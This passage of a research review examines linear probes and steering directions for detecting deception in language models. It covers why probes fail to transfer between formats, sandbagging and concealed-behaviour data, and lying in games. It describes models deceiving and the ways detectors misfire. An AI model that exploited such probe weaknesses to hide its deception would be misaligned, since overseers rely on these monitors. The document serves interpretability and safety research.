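That near-chance average includes five scores far below chance. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses in reverse in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.273 in Gemma-2-9B. These five scores average 0.21, and the other 25 average 0.52.

The role-play probe that Yoo and Skapars trained in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They used layer 15 of 32, while the replication used a layer 27.5% of the way through the model. They also excluded ambiguous examples and scaled the activations differently. If choices like these can change the score that much, neither score is strong evidence of how the model represents deception.

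The near-perfect scores within the sandbagging data are also suspicious. AUROC was at least 0.99 even in the 1B model, which may be too small to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The follow-up to the replication, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, points to a possible shortcut. The questions came from two collections, one of general exam questions and one about hazardous knowledge, and a question's collection alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. High accuracy within a data set normally shows that the data contain a deception signal that a transferred probe could find, but here it may show only that the two collections differ.

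### What a reversed score reveals

A consistently reversed ranking still carries information about the labels. Changing the sign of every score would raise an AUROC from 0.157 to 0.843. Across the five models, the reversed probes would have AUROCs between about 0.73 and 0.84.

However, we know the sign is wrong only because the sandbagging responses have labels. Without labels, the scores might form two groups, but we could not tell which was deceptive. A few labels would be enough to determine the sign. If the true AUROC is 0.157, one pair of an honest and a deceptive response gives the correct sign 84% of the time, and the majority of five independent pairs does so 97% of the time. But these labels come from the new condition, so a reversed probe that works there does not count as successful transfer.

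The agreement between the five models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all processed the same texts with the same labels. A cue in those texts could reverse the ranking in every model.

Such a cue can reverse the ranking even if the model represents deception identically in both formats. Suppose deception shifts activations along the first axis and a cue shifts them along the second, with noise of standard deviation 1 on each. In format A, half the difference between the deceptive and honest means is $d_A = (1, 1)$. In format B, the cue is stronger and goes with honesty, so $d_B = (1, -3)$. The AUROCs are:

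| Probe | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the difference of means in A | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| (1, 0), deception alone | 0.921 | 0.921 |

An experimenter who trains a probe on format A may conclude from its score on format B that the model represents deception in the opposite way there.

Jayabahu found a similar case in the secret-bit game. After training with rewards, a Gemma-2-9B model lied to the rival on every test trial. Truth probes fitted on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the failed transfer does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

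On rival trials, the required answer is the opposite of the true bit, so any probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The failed truth probe predicted the required answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994.

### Thresholds, scaling and layers

A baseline shift is the easiest cause of failure to identify, because it lowers accuracy but not AUROC. It therefore cannot directly explain the results on small models, which are reported as AUROC. But the way researchers prepare the activations can turn a baseline shift into a change in ranking, which can lower AUROC.

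The follow-up to the replication subtracted the training mean from each activation and then scaled it to length 1. Suppose that, after the subtraction, the honest mean in a new format is (3, 0) and the deceptive mean is (5, 4). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives them scores of 3 and 5, which is the correct order. After scaling, the scores are 1.00 and 0.78, which is the reverse order. Subtracting the new format's own mean of (4, 2) before scaling would remove the offset between the formats and give scores of −0.45 and 0.45, which is the correct order again. Repeating the replication with each data set centred separately would show whether scaling contributed to its reversed scores.

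Neuroscientists have a similar problem interpreting failed transfer. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023) warn in *Testing the generalization of neural representations* that filters that remove slow changes from brain recordings may cause much of the below-chance transfer reported between time points.

The choice of layer can matter just as much. In all of Jayabahu's main examples of truth probes that reversed at the last layer, probes fitted the same way reached an AUROC of 1.000 at some earlier layer. An experimenter who tested only the last layer would have missed this.

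Scores on the training format may not identify the right layer either. Von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For two probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B, this rule would have selected layers 4 and 5 out of 80, but they instead used a separate role-play data set to choose layers 22 and 36. An early layer may score well only because it reflects the prompts' vocabulary, as in the experiment with five wordings.

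To rule out these causes, an experimenter should report AUROC, repeat the test with and without scaling, and run it at every layer and at several token positions. If a probe fails at one layer but succeeds at another, the model has a shared direction at the second layer, provided that the probe also succeeds on formats that were not used to choose the layer.

### Different directions or narrow training data

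Kumar also tried to find out why deception probes fail in the Gemma 3 models. The data included factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, role-play, and answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. Kumar compared four hypotheses about what the probes detect:

- a single direction that works for all the data sets;
- a subspace, meaning several directions that together carry the signal;
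- a cone, where deceptive activations are sums of several directions with positive weights;
- the model's uncertainty about its next token, measured by entropy.

The evidence against uncertainty is good. After Kumar removed the part of the signal that entropy could predict, AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

Kumar also rejects a single deception direction, partly because a probe restricted to one principal component reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe using five exceeded 0.90 in every model. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. A linear probe combines all its components into one direction, so this result is compatible with a single deception direction. It shows only that the best direction for detecting deception is not the one along which the data vary most.

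The other evidence against a single direction is that probes transferred poorly between data sets. To check whether the choice of layer was responsible, Kumar compared three versions of each transferred probe in the 12B and 27B models:

1. The probe is trained and tested at the best layer for the training data.
2. The same weights are applied at the best layer for the test data.
3. A new probe is trained on the original training data at that second layer.

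Changing the layer and retraining lowered AUROC by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model, leaving shortfalls of 0.336 and 0.425. Kumar concludes that the directions differ between the data sets.

This comparison makes a simple mismatch between the two best layers unlikely, but it does not test the other layers. The AUROCs on ordinary data are at least 0.998, so the best layer for a data set may be only slightly better than many others. The remaining shortfall also includes any error from training on a narrow data set, because the third probe has the same training examples as the first.

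Kumar's experiment with eight styles (pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic) shows how large that error can be. In the 27B model, a probe trained only on neutral text had a mean AUROC of 0.485 across the eight styles. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the mean on the other four was 0.983. In the 4B model, the corresponding scores were 0.759 and 0.979.

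It is less clear that the recovered direction represents deception. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. Suppose a probe detected only actual lies, so that it could not distinguish these examples from honest ones. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the deceptive class, the highest AUROC it could be expected to reach is

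$$(1 - p) \times 1 + p \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{p}{2},$$

or about 0.80 to 0.86. Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998 on the neutral data, so they probably detected the instruction. Adding styles revealed a direction that transfers, but this may be a shared representation of being told to lie.

### Rescue or hindsight

Repairing a failed probe may show that the shared representation was there all along, depending on what information about the test condition the repair used.

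| Repair | AUROC before | AUROC after | What it used from the test condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| More styles in training (Kumar, 27B) | 0.485 | 0.983 | Nothing |
| False answers that obey instructions added to training (von Klinski and colleagues, bracket test) | 0.105 | 1.000 | No examples, but knowledge of the cue |
| Components chosen by a language model (Yoo and Skapars, insider-trading reports) | 0.706 | 0.881 | Nothing |
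| Components chosen by a search (Yoo and Skapars, insider-trading reports) | 0.706 | 0.929 | Labels, to choose the components |
| Sign reversed (replication, Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.157 | 0.843 | Labels, to choose the sign |
| Both ally and rival trials in training (Jayabahu, Gemma-2-9B) | 0.006 | 1.000 | Labels, to fit the weights |

Jayabahu's repair shows that a single probe can recover the true bit on rival trials when trained on labelled examples of them. This counts against the suspicion that the truth has disappeared from the activations, but it does not show that the ally trials alone could have identified that probe.

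The search by Yoo and Skapars is harder to interpret because they fitted the weights on role-play data alone. They started with no components, repeatedly added whichever of the 100 principal components most improved AUROC on the target data, and stopped when no addition helped. They chose the components on four-fifths of the target examples and tested the probe on the rest, which guards against fitting individual examples but not against choosing components that happen to suit that data set.

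A search like this can succeed even if the two data sets have unrelated coding directions. Suppose the 100 components are uncorrelated and contribute equally to the difference between honest and deceptive responses in the target data, and the role-play probe gives them weights of equal size, with signs unrelated to the target. About half the signs will be correct by chance, so the full probe will have an AUROC close to 0.5. If the search keeps only the 50 components with the correct sign, the probe will have $\sqrt{50/100}$, or 71%, of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio. If the best possible AUROC is 0.95, the reduced probe will reach 0.88. The real search kept far fewer components, but it could select those that contributed most.

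In one comparison, Yoo and Skapars chose the components that best separated the sandbagging responses but kept the weights fitted on role-play, and AUROC fell below chance. This suggests that many of the most useful components had role-play weights with the wrong sign for sandbagging.

If the search had found a general deception subspace, we would expect it to choose many of the same components for each target. It chose 13, 7 and 15 components for the three targets. No component was in all three sets, and five were in two. Three random sets of these sizes would have about four such overlaps on average. The sets for the two insider-trading targets had no components in common, so the probes built from them were perpendicular. The search therefore found a separate solution for each target, as we would expect if it chose components with hindsight. This does not rule out a common subspace, because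 different sets might work equally well for the same target.

The selection by a language model is better evidence because it used no target data. GPT-5-mini rated how useful each component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, based on the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on it. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top score in two separate runs. These components performed much better on insider-trading reports than the 19 with the most variance or the 81 that were left out, but on sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

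The researchers could strengthen this result by comparing it with results from random sets of 19 components. The component descriptions suggest a simpler explanation than deception. Several of the selected components contrast denying or deflecting with admitting or giving details, and a trader who conceals a tip also denies having used it. A direction for denial could therefore transfer from role-play to insider trading, but it would be less useful for multiple-choice answers.

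Von Klinski and colleagues used no examples from the bracket test to repair the probe, but they designed the new training data after finding that existing probes tracked obedience. The probe's AUROC of 0.976 on the characters with a shared prompt is better evidence of a shared direction, because the training data included no such characters.

### When transfer works in only one direction

Probes may transfer from format A to format B but not from B to A. A difference in noise between the formats can produce this result even if the model represents deception the same way in both.

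Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, used simulated brain scans to show that a difference in noise can make classifiers transfer better in one direction than the other. They created two data sets, with each condition's pattern of activity identical in both, and added different amounts of noise. Classifiers transferred better from the noisier data to the cleaner data than the reverse. The difference in accuracy was more than 10 percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one data set and above 0.4 in the other.

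This seems backwards, since cleaner data should produce a better classifier. They do, but that classifier then has to work on noisy examples. Let $D$ be the length of $d_f$, which is the same vector in both formats, and let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the noise along each of $p$ dimensions. If we train a difference-of-means probe on $n$ examples of each class in format A, the cosine between the probe and the true coding direction is approximately

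$$c_A = \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + p\,\sigma_A^2/(2n)}} .$$

The probe's signal-to-noise ratio on format B is $c_A D/\sigma_B$. Noise in the test data lowers this ratio directly by increasing $\sigma_B$, but noise in the training data affects it only through $c_A$, which stays fairly high even with noisy data if there are enough training examples.

For example, let $D = 1$, $p = 1000$, $n = 1000$, $\sigma_A = 2$ and $\sigma_B = 0.5$. The AUROCs are approximately:

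| Trained on | Tested on A (noisy) | Tested on B (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| A (noisy) | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| B (clean) | 0.75 | 0.996 |

Transfer looks excellent from A to B and mediocre from B to A, although the coding directions are identical. On format A, the probe trained on B does better than the probe trained on A, and no linear probe could score above 0.76. Comparing the transferred probe with one trained on the test format therefore helps to identify this kind of failure.

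Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated data in which the informative voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) of one data set were a subset of those in the other. Even with equal noise, transfer was better from the data set with fewer informative voxels to the one with more. A deception probe could behave the same way if one format had only the signal for deception and the other also had a strong cue.

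Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting transfer in both directions but basing the conclusion about similarity on the better score. This is reasonable if the data sets differ only in noise. In deception studies, the better score may also come from a shared cue or a chance alignment, so it needs the same controls as any other successful transfer. Kumar's cone hypothesis predicts asymmetry, but asymmetry is weak evidence for it unless the two data sets have similar noise. The same caution applies to the asymmetry Luikham found between instructed and spontaneous deception.

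### Evidence for a real absence

Sandhaeger and Siegel give a more direct way to test whether two representations differ. They measure how far apart two classes are relative to the noise, using a squared distance called the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. Let $I_A$ and $I_B$ be this distance in each condition, and let $I_{AB}$ be the corresponding measure of transfer, which combines the class difference in one condition with the class difference in the other. If the coding directions are identical, we should expect

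$$I_{AB} \approx \sqrt{I_A\,I_B} .$$

Suppose the within-condition values are $I_A = 0.25$ and $I_B = 4$, and the transfer value is $I_{AB} = 0.4$. Identical coding directions would give a transfer value of 1, so the measured value is 40% of what we should expect. If the noise has the same covariance in both conditions, this ratio is the cosine between the coding directions after correcting for noise. Researchers often compare transfer with the smaller within-condition value, which is 0.25 here, and would therefore miss the shortfall.

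A ratio well below 1 would show that the directions are not identical, but a ratio of 0.4 is also evidence that they have something in common. Only a ratio close to 0 would support the claim that they are unrelated. The method does not work for classifier accuracy or AUROC, because both level off as the classes become further apart.

This calculation compares the whole difference between the honest and deceptive examples, including any cues. In the toy example with the reversed cue, the ratio would be negative even though the deception signal is identical in both formats. The experimenter therefore has to balance the cues before using a low ratio as evidence about deception.

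A failed transfer is easier to interpret if researchers also test a second variable that should transfer, using the same activations and training procedure. Zeng and Wang's experiment included such a variable, the identity of the current word, which generalised across contexts even when context itself generalised poorly. In a deception study, the second variable could be the topic of the question. If a probe for topic transferred between formats but a probe for deception did not, we could rule out the possibility that the deception probe failed because the procedure cannot detect any shared direction.

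Jayabahu's game may be an example of a real difference. In a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B model, truth probes fitted on both ally and rival trials of the version that states the secret bit scored as low as 0.282 on the version where the model has to infer it. Probes trained on the inferred version reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the bit could be decoded in that version. A probe trained on the stated version may detect a copy of the bit from the prompt, and there is no bit in the prompt to copy when the model has to infer it. But the two sets of scores come from different subsets of the trials, and a cue that reverses between the versions could also produce a score below 0.5.

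Hopkins and colleagues at Anthropic provide the strongest evidence that training on more varied kinds of deception may not be enough for detectors to transfer to new kinds. But their detectors were fine-tuned models, so the poor transfer does not measure the angle between coding directions. A comparable experiment on format would train linear probes on many formats of the same lie, with the cues balanced, and test them at every layer on unseen formats. If these probes stayed near 0.5 while probes trained on each new format succeeded, the model would most likely have no linear deception direction common to those formats. It could still represent deception in a common way that no linear probe can detect.

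## Whether the model uses the shared direction

A deception probe can transfer to a new format even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe detects. In neuroscience, the monkeys' error trials suggested a link between abstract geometry and behaviour, and Zeng and Wang tested for the same link in language models by retraining them. Researchers studying deception usually test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the model lies more or less.

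### Good probes can be poor controls

Suppose deception shifts an activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The later layers use only the first entry to produce the output, and the second is an unused by-product. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first entry and 0.1 on the second.

The best linear probe has weights (1, 100), because the second entry is so much cleaner. Its AUROC is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.92 for the difference of means, (1, 1). We can then steer with each direction, scaled so that it raises its own probe's score by the gap between the honest and deceptive means:

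| Direction | AUROC as a probe | What steering adds to the activation | Change in the entry the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.92 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Best linear probe | 1.00 | (0.01, 1.01) | 0.01 |

The better probe has a hundredth of the other's effect on the model's output. Both entries would still look equally abstract in a transfer test if deception shifted them in the same way in every format.

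### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science generally hold that a state represents something only if the system uses the information in that state. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies this idea to language models with three criteria. Under these criteria, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

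A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Harding would remove the information about one property, leave the information about other properties intact, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model relies on a representation of whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer together. A switch to "was" would not count as evidence of use, even if it made the output worse.

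Misrepresentation matters because a representation should help explain failures as well as successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that mislabels an input because it represents two different inputs as the same. *Representation in large language models* (2025) doesn't include a separate criterion for misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own.

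In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence includes giving the same answer when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity means that one decoding scheme works across subjects, so a direction whose sign flips between subjects does not qualify. They treat all four requirements as matters of degree.

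We can adapt both lists to deception and ask which requirements a cross-format test addresses:

| Requirement | What it means for deception | Does cross-format transfer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | Activations separate deceptive from honest responses | Yes |
| Coherence | Rewording the prompt does not change the result | Yes, for rewording |
| Uniformity | The same direction works across subjects | Only if the subject changes too |
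| Use | The model relies on the direction when it deceives | No |
| Misrepresentation | The activation can be wrong about a response and lead the model to act on the error | No |

It may be easier to test whether a model uses a deception direction than whether it uses a belief direction. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a model whether it is informing or deceiving, so it is hard to predict what changing a belief will do. But if a model relies on a deception direction to deceive, removing that direction should make it deceive less.

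### Spontaneous and instructed deception in one model

Luikham tested reading and steering in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the sets of instructed and spontaneous deception described earlier. Luikham calculated the directions as differences of means, separately for fabrication and omission. At layer 35, averaged over response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission.

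Luikham compares these values with 0.011, the typical cosine between random directions in 8,192 dimensions. This chance baseline is too low if the activations effectively vary along only 200 dimensions, where the typical cosine would be about 0.07. The measured values are still far above 0.07, so the two settings appear to share a component.

Probes also transferred in both directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on honest and deceptive examples) of 0.980 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on spontaneous deception. This gap overstates the asymmetry, because spontaneous deception was harder to detect. Probes trained and tested on the same type of deception reached 1.000 on instructed deception and 0.934 on spontaneous deception, so the transferred probes kept 98% and 96%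 of that accuracy, respectively. The two transferred probes were also trained on different tokens, with response tokens used for spontaneous deception and the last token of the prompt for instructed deception.

For steering, Luikham added the directions at every token in layers 19 to 32. A language model then scored each response for fabrication and omission from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores at the strength that worked best, using directions from the last token of the prompt:

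| Prompts and intended effect | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous: less fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Spontaneous: less omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Spontaneous: more fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Spontaneous: more omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Told to fabricate: less fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
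| Told to omit: less omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |
| Told to be honest: more fabrication | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Told to be honest: more omission | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |

Directions from one setting clearly changed behaviour in the other. The instructed directions generally transferred better, and their advantage was largest for fabrication. On spontaneous prompts, however, the spontaneous omission direction had a slightly larger effect than the instructed one.

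Because spontaneous fabrications were rare, Luikham looked separately at the scenarios where the model had fabricated without steering. Subtracting the instructed direction brought the fabrication score below 50 in 96.6% of these cases, and subtracting the spontaneous direction did so in 86.2%. Subtracting random directions did so in 35% on average, so many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt. The first two percentages would fit 28 and 25 cases out of 29, in which case the two directions would differ by only three responses.

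### Different tokens for reading and steering

The last token of the prompt gave the best steering directions but was a poor place to detect spontaneous deception. The model had not yet written anything at that point, so the activation may have reflected the pressures in the prompt but not whether the model would deceive.

The instructed and spontaneous directions at this token were also nearly perpendicular at layer 35, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Both could still steer the model. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect even in a simple linear model. For example, if the later layers respond to the sum of two entries, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) changes the output equally. Successful steering in both settings therefore does not show that the settings share a direction. Luikham steered at layers earlier than 35, so the cosines at those layers would be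 more informative.

The two settings were better aligned at response tokens than at the last prompt token, but directions from response tokens steered less well and did more damage. Luikham measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction raised perplexity from 4.81 to 7.28 when the direction came from the last prompt token, and to 48.17 when it came from the response. The best evidence that the two settings share a direction therefore comes from response tokens, while the best evidence that their directions control behaviour comes from the last prompt token.

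### Subtracting a direction is not removing it

Luikham's instructed directions contrast an instruction to deceive with an instruction to be honest. Subtracting such a direction may have much the same effect as telling the model to be honest. The model could then stop deceiving even if its spontaneous deception did not depend on that direction.

Suppose an instruction to deceive puts the activation at +1 along the direction and an instruction to be honest puts it at −1. Without either instruction, the activation stays at 0 whether or not the model deceives. If the model is deceiving spontaneously, subtracting 2 moves the activation to −2, past the −1 produced by an instruction to be honest. The model may well then tell the truth, even though the direction played no part in the original deception.

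To test whether it did, we can remove the variation along the direction instead. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $m$ is the mean activation over honest and deceptive examples, we replace each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \big[\hat v \cdot (x - m)\big]\,\hat v .$$

Every activation then has the same value along $\hat v$. In the example, this value is 0, so removal leaves the spontaneously deceptive response unchanged. If the model had relied on the direction to deceive, removal should have reduced deception.

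One of Luikham's results fits the idea that the instructed direction works like an added instruction. Steering with the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts by 78.6 points, while steering with the direction taken from spontaneous fabrication raised it by 39.7. If steering only strengthened the process behind spontaneous fabrication, we might expect the spontaneous direction to work at least as well. Luikham suggests instead that instructed deception is more explicit in the model's activations and therefore gives a more powerful direction. Removing the instructed direction on spontaneous prompts would help decide between these explanations.

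### Directions that read but do not steer

Nyoma, whose probes had transferred between role-play and bluffing, tried to make Qwen2.5-1.5B lie by adding the direction from honest answers to lies. The test used eight questions that the model could answer correctly. The correct answer disappeared from the output in all eight cases, which at first looked like success, but no layer or strength produced a plausible false answer to any of the questions. For example, the model answered "Snowfall" instead of Everest. Subtracting the direction from deceptive prompts restored the truth in 0 out of 8 cases.

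Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is readable but not writable. The experiment gives this general claim only limited support. With eight facts, a true success rate of 30% would still produce no successes about 6% of the time. The main direction also came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, so it is not surprising that adding it produced fiction. Nyoma repeated the test with a direction from the bluffing game, but that direction did no better.

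Bajwa and Poesio compared several directions for detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using instruction pairs as training data. Logistic regression was the best detector on new data sets, with an AUROC of 0.722 when they combined the two sets. The difference of means was better at steering by their main measure, as in the toy example.

That measure depends on the model's own judgement. The model reads a transcript and answers whether the assistant was deceptive, and the researchers subtract the probability of "no" from that of "yes". They then steer the honest transcripts and calculate

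$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{steered honest} - \text{honest}}{\text{deceptive} - \text{honest}} .$$

If the honest transcripts score −0.6, the deceptive ones 0.2 and the steered honest ones −0.2, the effect is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Steering has moved the model's judgement halfway from honest to deceptive.

On AI Liar, a set of 54 examples, the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.992. When Bajwa and Poesio steered with the same kind of direction at twice the standard strength, the effect was only 0.046. On role-play data, no probe had an AUROC above 0.706, but the steering effect was 0.349. How well a direction detected deception in a new data set was therefore a poor guide to how well it steered the model there. Strong steering in the opposite direction on the role-play data also made the model more likely to call the transcripts deceptive, by 0.116, so the role-play effect was not entirely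 specific.

Steering hardly changed what the model wrote. Another language model rated the responses for deception from 1 to 10, and the average rating stayed within 1.4 points of its starting value on both data sets. So a direction can influence how a model judges someone else's deception without making the model deceive.

The difference of means does not always give the best steering direction. For sycophancy, a probe that learned which tokens to weight steered best by the same measure, while a difference of means at the last token was the best detector. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the data caused this result, because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their final words and averaging over the whole reply diluted that difference.

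### One direction against four sources of dishonesty

The broadest successful transfer of steering comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They derived a single honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts were identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They used logistic regression to find the direction, which was close to the difference-of-means direction.

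They then used the direction on dishonesty with four other sources:

| Source of dishonesty | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to contradict known facts (the MASK benchmark) | Honesty score | 53.6% | 75.5–81.2% |
| A game in which impostors must hide their role (Among Us) | Win rate of the impostors' opponents | 49% | 80–95% |
| Training to conceal a behaviour (AuditBench) | Concealed behaviours discovered | 42–44% | 83–91% |
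| Training on risky financial advice, which made the model broadly misaligned | Honesty score on MASK | 46.2% | 74.6–79.4% |

In the last two cases, Herbster and colleagues applied the direction from the original model to versions with further training. The four settings differ widely in format, so the effect is unlikely to depend on the wording of the original scenarios.

Some of the gains came with a loss of ability. The highest scores on MASK and in the game came from a method that moves a token's position along the honesty direction to a fixed point on the honest side whenever it falls below a threshold. On ordinary tasks, this version of Llama won only about 9% of comparisons with the unsteered model, where 50% would mean equal quality. Many activations from ordinary text fell below the threshold although nothing dishonest was happening. The direction was useful in new settings, but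 its threshold did not carry over.

A gentler method moves each token in proportion to how far below the threshold it lies:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m,$$

where $\rho$ is the token's position along the direction, $m$ is now the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, a token 3 units below the threshold ends up 3 units above it, while a token just below it barely moves. This version won about 42% of comparisons. It still raised the MASK score to 75.5% and the opponents' win rate to 80%, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The game result needs more caution than the others, because impostors can lose by playing badly as well as by confessing.

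These results show that pushing a model along one direction can make it more honest in many settings. But the push may again work like an instruction to report truthfully, so the model's dishonesty in each setting may not have depended on that direction.

### Stable representations and the ones that drive behaviour

A model could have a format-invariant representation but still rely mainly on format-specific ones. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports this pattern for relations between words, such as antonyms and synonyms. It selects attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, in two ways.

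One method identifies attention heads that affect the answer. The model reads a prompt with antonym pairs such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by "clean →". The researchers store each head's average output on prompts like this. They then break the relation by changing the pairs to "house → cold" and "eagle → small", insert the stored output of one head at a time, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. Adding the stored outputs of the most effective heads gives a function vector.

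The other method selects heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, whether the prompt is open-ended or multiple-choice, in English or another language. The sum of these heads' outputs is a concept vector. The two methods' top 20 heads had none in common in Llama 3.1 70B, and between one and four in common in the three other models.

To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations and ended the prompt with "salty →". Without steering, the model gave the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. They then added antonym vectors taken from three formats. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points:

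| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", a French word fragment, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector was slightly stronger when the formats matched, but only the concept vector promoted the right answer from every format. We would look for this pattern in a format-invariant deception direction. However, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The researchers suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already present in the prompt. They also raise the possibility that the heads behind concept vectors are a backup the model does not normally need.

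If deception works similarly, a shared direction might increase deception when the prompt already raises the possibility, but not when the prompt is a plain question. That could help explain why Luikham succeeded and Nyoma failed. Luikham's spontaneous prompts contained an incentive to deceive, and even the prompts that instructed the model to be honest began with definitions of fabrication and omission. Nyoma tried to make the model lie in response to questions it normally answered correctly. The experiments also differ in model size, layers and data, so this is only one possible explanation.

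Comparing steering directions for deception with function vectors may exaggerate how much the steering directions depend on format. Subtracting honest from deceptive activations within one format removes the offset that the format adds to both, but a function vector still includes that offset.

### A test of both transfer and use

A combined test would start with the direction that transferred as a probe. Suppose the experimenter finds it using quiz sheets that ask for the capital of Australia, and chooses the layer, tokens and steering strength on those quiz sheets alone. The experimenter then applies it without changes to emails and German prompts that contain the same kind of deception. To show that the model uses the shared direction, the results would have to meet four conditions:

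1. Adding the direction to an honest email prompt makes the model give a plausible false answer, such as "Sydney". Removing it from a deceptive one makes "Canberra" more likely.
2. The responses remain coherent, so an answer like Nyoma's "Snowfall" counts as a failure.
3. The model's tone, response length and performance on unrelated tasks stay about the same, as do the scores of probes for other properties.
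4. The effect is larger than that of random directions of the same length and of directions built from other contrasts, such as fiction against fact or confidence against uncertainty.

The other contrasts are necessary because random directions are a weak control. At the strength in Luikham's table, subtracting random directions raised perplexity only from 4.81 to about 5.2, whereas subtracting the deception directions raised it to between 7.3 and 8.5. Most random directions evidently have little effect on the model's output, so almost any direction the model does use could change its behaviour more.

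The experimenter should also steer each new format with a direction found in that format, to show how large an effect is possible. In Luikham's experiment, the spontaneous direction raised fabrication on prompts with an honest instruction by 22.0 points, while the instructed direction, which came from that setting, raised it by 77.9. The spontaneous direction's effect was far above chance but only 28% as large.

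A failure would be harder to interpret. Harding notes that backup mechanisms can hide the effect of an intervention, and that a large change can push activations so far from their usual values that the model behaves strangely. Removing one direction may also leave the same information in others. The experimenter would have to remove the information from every direction a plausible probe could use before concluding that the model does not rely on that information.

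Luikham's experiment comes closest to this test. It included steering across settings, random directions and checks on coherence, but it did not remove the steering directions or compare them with other contrasts. Its two settings also differed in the kind of deception as well as the format. Applying the same methods to one kind of lie in several formats would show whether a direction shared across formats also controls the lie in each format.
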